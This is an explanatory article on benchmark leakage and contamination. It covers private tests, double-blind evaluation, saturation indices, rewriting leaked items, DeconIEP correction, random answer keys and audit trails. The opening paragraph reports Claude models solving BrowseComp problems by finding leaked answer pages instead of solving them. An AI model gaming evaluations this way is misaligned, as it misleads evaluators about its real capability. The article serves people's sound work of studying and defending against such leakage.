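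Anthropic then searched its BrowseComp runs for answers that models had reached in unintended ways. An improved search flagged three more in the best single-agent run of Opus 4.6, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%, according to Anthropic's corrected system card. In multi-agent runs, the search flagged 11 problems each for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran these problems, Opus 4.6 still solved eight and Sonnet 4.6 solved five. As in Cursor's tests, the models could have found many of the answers without the leaked pages. These corrections cover only the cases that an earlier search had missed, so they understate the full effect of looking up answers.

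### Keeping the items private

An owner who keeps the key secret has a held-out test, whose items neither the public nor developers can read. To test a company's model, the owner can send the questions to the company's service, but they then pass through its computers, and the owner has to trust a promise not to store them. The company can hand over the model instead, at the risk of losing its trade secrets.

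In August 2026 Google announced a pilot that avoids this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a sealed computing environment in which a Gemini Flash Lite model answers confidential questions. The environment hides the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google, and cryptographic checks confirm both. It runs on Google's own cloud service, so evaluators still rely on security technology that Google supplies. The pilot's partners include Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks.

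Agreements about access can be hard for outsiders to judge, as a dispute over FrontierMath showed. Epoch AI built this set of very hard mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Few people outside the two organisations knew this when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding some from OpenAI for an independent check. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer could keep such a promise and still use them to choose between versions of a model.

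A hidden test can lose its value even if no one sees its items, because every score reveals something about the answers. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, describe this as the main difficulty in running the leaderboards for MS MARCO, a set of search tasks. *The Ladder* (2015) warned that competitors who submit repeatedly may overfit to the hidden data.

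Repeated submissions to a hidden test can raise a developer's best score by chance alone. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, to a test of 400 items. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 74%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the gain is smaller in practice. Test owners can limit the number of submissions, or publish a new score only if it clearly beats the developer's previous best.

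### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 56 public and four private benchmarks and found no significant difference in saturation, their term for the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. The study appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It calculates a saturation index from the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

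index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the top five are too close to separate. The study counts 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The standard error unusually replaces the number of items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top scores on a test of that size are 90% and 88%, the index is about 0.8. With all 10,000 items in the formula, it would be almost zero. When the team used the full number of items, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, although the overall order of the benchmarks remained similar.

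Four private benchmarks are also too few to rule out a large benefit. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time, given that 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated overall. Akhtar and colleagues also compared the index itself, which contains more information than a yes-or-no category, but any estimate from four benchmarks is still very uncertain.

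The result is weak evidence about leakage in any case, since a private test can become saturated once the best models learn to do the task. Leakage can even make a public test look less saturated, because a leak that helps one model widens the gap between the top scores. The data therefore do not show that private items leaked or that leakage does not harm public tests. They do support the advice from Akhtar and colleagues that owners should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. The researchers link saturation more closely to a benchmark's age and small size, and recommend larger tests and hidden subsets that change regularly.

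### Rewriting leaked items

If a model has memorised a question's wording, a benchmark's owner might be able to keep using the question by rewriting it. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting questions on five benchmarks. They chose ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three leakage detectors, including Min-K% Prob and the ordering test, then deliberately leaked the benchmarks to the models. In the mild version, they trained the models for one pass on the test mixed with 20,000 other examples. In the intensive version, they trained them on only the test for three passes.

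A good rewrite should leave a clean model's results unchanged and give a leaky model no advantage. Sun and colleagues measured both question by question:

fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the old and new versions

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the clean and the leaky model get the same result

Average accuracy can hide a change in what a test measures. If a model solves questions 1 and 2 of five in the original test and questions 4 and 5 in the rewritten one, its accuracy is 40% both times, but its fidelity is only 20%. The table gives some of the MMLU results, in per cent.

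| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Typing errors | 92.7 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| Synonyms | 93.5 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Six changes combined | 68.6 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| New analysis question on the same topic | 66.6 | 97.0 | 96.4 |

Small edits offered almost no protection, which fits Opoku and Banahene's finding that most of a leak's effect can survive a paraphrase. None of the rewrites meant to preserve meaning did significantly better than the untouched test on all five benchmarks. New questions on the same topics resisted the leak well but measured something else. A fidelity of 66.6% is weaker than it sounds because some agreement arises by chance. A model that gets 70% right on each of two unrelated tests would get the same result on 58% of paired questions.

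Rewriting can also change a question's correct answer or its difficulty. The combined rewrite of a TruthfulQA question about the voting age added that the election was in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another question, about the products of hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, became a harder comparison with other neutralisation reactions. Someone has to check for such changes by hand, which removes much of the saving.

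The one clear success was translating RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, into Chinese. This raised resistance under a mild leak from 70.9% to 96.6%, with a fidelity of 96.2%. The models had evidently learned the invented facts in a form tied to English. The same translation did not improve resistance on MMLU, so owners would have to test a rewrite on each benchmark before relying on it.

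Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, warn that rewriting a test question might even help a model recall the leaked original. They had copies of a model delete, reword and add noise to parts of each question, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. Several models sometimes scored higher this way than in the control, where one copy passed on the full question. Song and colleagues consider leakage the likely cause, because damaged questions should be harder. But the damaged condition could use several copies while the control used only one, and the extra processing could have helped the model even without a leak. With only 100 questions, small gains could also be due to chance.

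### Correcting the answers at test time

Other methods intervene in the model while it answers and leave the test unchanged. DeconIEP, from Chai and colleagues, changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token inside the model. A small network learns which changes make the suspect model's answers resemble those of a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. The network trains on 400 benchmark questions that are not in the test, and a fixed limit keeps every change small.

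Chai and colleagues leaked items from MMLU or TruthfulQA to three models and compared DeconIEP with older methods. Of the older methods, one rewrites the question, one samples many responses to estimate a clean model's output, and one switches off neurons that seem to store leaked answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on the leaked items, which should ideally match the clean model's accuracy.

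| Model and test | Clean model | Leaky model | Rewriting | Sampling | Neuron editing | DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 22.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 53.5 | 66.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 41.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 88.0 | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6 | 92.1 | 88.6 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
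| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 96.6 | 81.8 | 53.6 |

DeconIEP's score was the closest to the clean model's in five of the six rows, but its remaining error ranged from less than a point to almost 25 points, and errors as large as the latter would reverse many rankings. Again, rewriting had almost no effect. Neuron editing and sampling sometimes pushed the score far below the clean model's. On the benchmark that had not leaked, DeconIEP lowered the score by only 0.9 to 4.1 points, while neuron editing lowered it by up to 25.6.

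An evaluator must decide how strong the correction should be. For Llama 3 on MMLU, raising the limit on the changes tenfold reduced the remaining error from 16.5 points to 3.2, but increased the loss on the clean benchmark from 4.1 points to 10.2. Researchers can use the clean model's score to identify the best setting in the experiment, but an evaluator testing a released model doesn't have the clean score and is trying to find it.

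DeconIEP pulls a model's answers towards those of an earlier version, the reference model, so it could remove any real mathematics the model learned from the developer's fine-tuning along with any memorised answers. Measuring the damage on an unrelated benchmark cannot rule this out. Outsiders also cannot apply DeconIEP to most commercial models, because it needs access to their embeddings. However, the reference model need not be perfectly clean, as results stayed stable when up to 30% of the test items had leaked to it too.

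### Answer keys chosen at random

Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025 that owners build a detector into the answer key. Each item has two valid answers, and the owner picks one at random as the key. For example, the problem about Janet's ducks could ask for her daily income in dollars, or that number plus one, and state that either is acceptable. The valid answers are 18 and 19, and a coin toss decides which one earns the point. A model that solves every problem but has not seen the key will score about 50%. If p is the share of problems a model can solve and f the share whose keys it has memorised, then:

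expected score = (1 − f) × p ÷ 2 + f

On a test of 1,000 items, a clean model has less than a 5% chance of scoring above about 52.7%, however capable it is. A higher score is therefore good evidence of leakage. As with a random canary, this limit on false positives comes from the coin tosses, so the evaluator doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

The plain score can miss leaks in weaker models. A model that solves half the problems and has memorised a fifth of the keys scores 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 40%, which would not raise suspicion. An owner who keeps both valid answers can run a better check by counting only the replies that give one of them. In this example the model gives a valid answer to 600 of the 1,000 problems, and 400 of those match the key. A model that had not seen the keys would match about 300.

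Random keys make differences between models harder to detect if the owner reports only the plain score. A ten-point difference in ability shrinks to five points, and for models that solve about 80% of the problems, an evaluator would need about six times as many items to detect it as reliably. Accepting either valid answer when measuring ability avoids this problem. The design also detects only leaked keys. If a developer trains a model on the questions with its own worked answers, the model's ability on those questions may rise, but it gets no better at guessing which valid answer was randomly chosen as the key. Owners also have to build a random choice between valid answers into each item, which suits arithmetic better than a software task graded by tests.

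### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would help readers allow for leaks but would not stop them. The audit trail would include leakage checks, a second score on any cleaner subset, how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, and how much uncertainty remains.

Companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that labs have seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic says in its announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that the companies still advertise the scores. He would apply the same rule to private benchmarks such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, because nobody outside the company can check the tasks.

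Benchmark owners would mostly be paying for expert time. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers examined each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Examining all 731 tasks this way would take 3,655 reviews. If each review took an hour and an engineer cost $100 an hour, the full audit would cost about $366,000. OpenAI published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task, so other evaluators would have to repeat the work to calculate a score on only the sound tasks.

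Developers who have saved the result for each task can easily compute a second score by averaging only the clean tasks. This score is less precise. Removing 30% of 731 tasks would widen the margin of error for a model scoring near 80% from about 2.9 points to 3.5. The clean tasks may also be easier or harder than the rest. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found accuracy gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the coding problems most and least similar to pre-training data. Leakage could cause such gaps, but problems that resemble common code may also be easier.

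Leakage checks would require more work from developers, who would have to search their training data and disclose what they found, which many avoid for commercial reasons. If an audit publishes the tests' unstated requirements, a later model could learn them from it. Test owners can prevent this by adding the missing details to the task descriptions, but they would then have to rerun the models.
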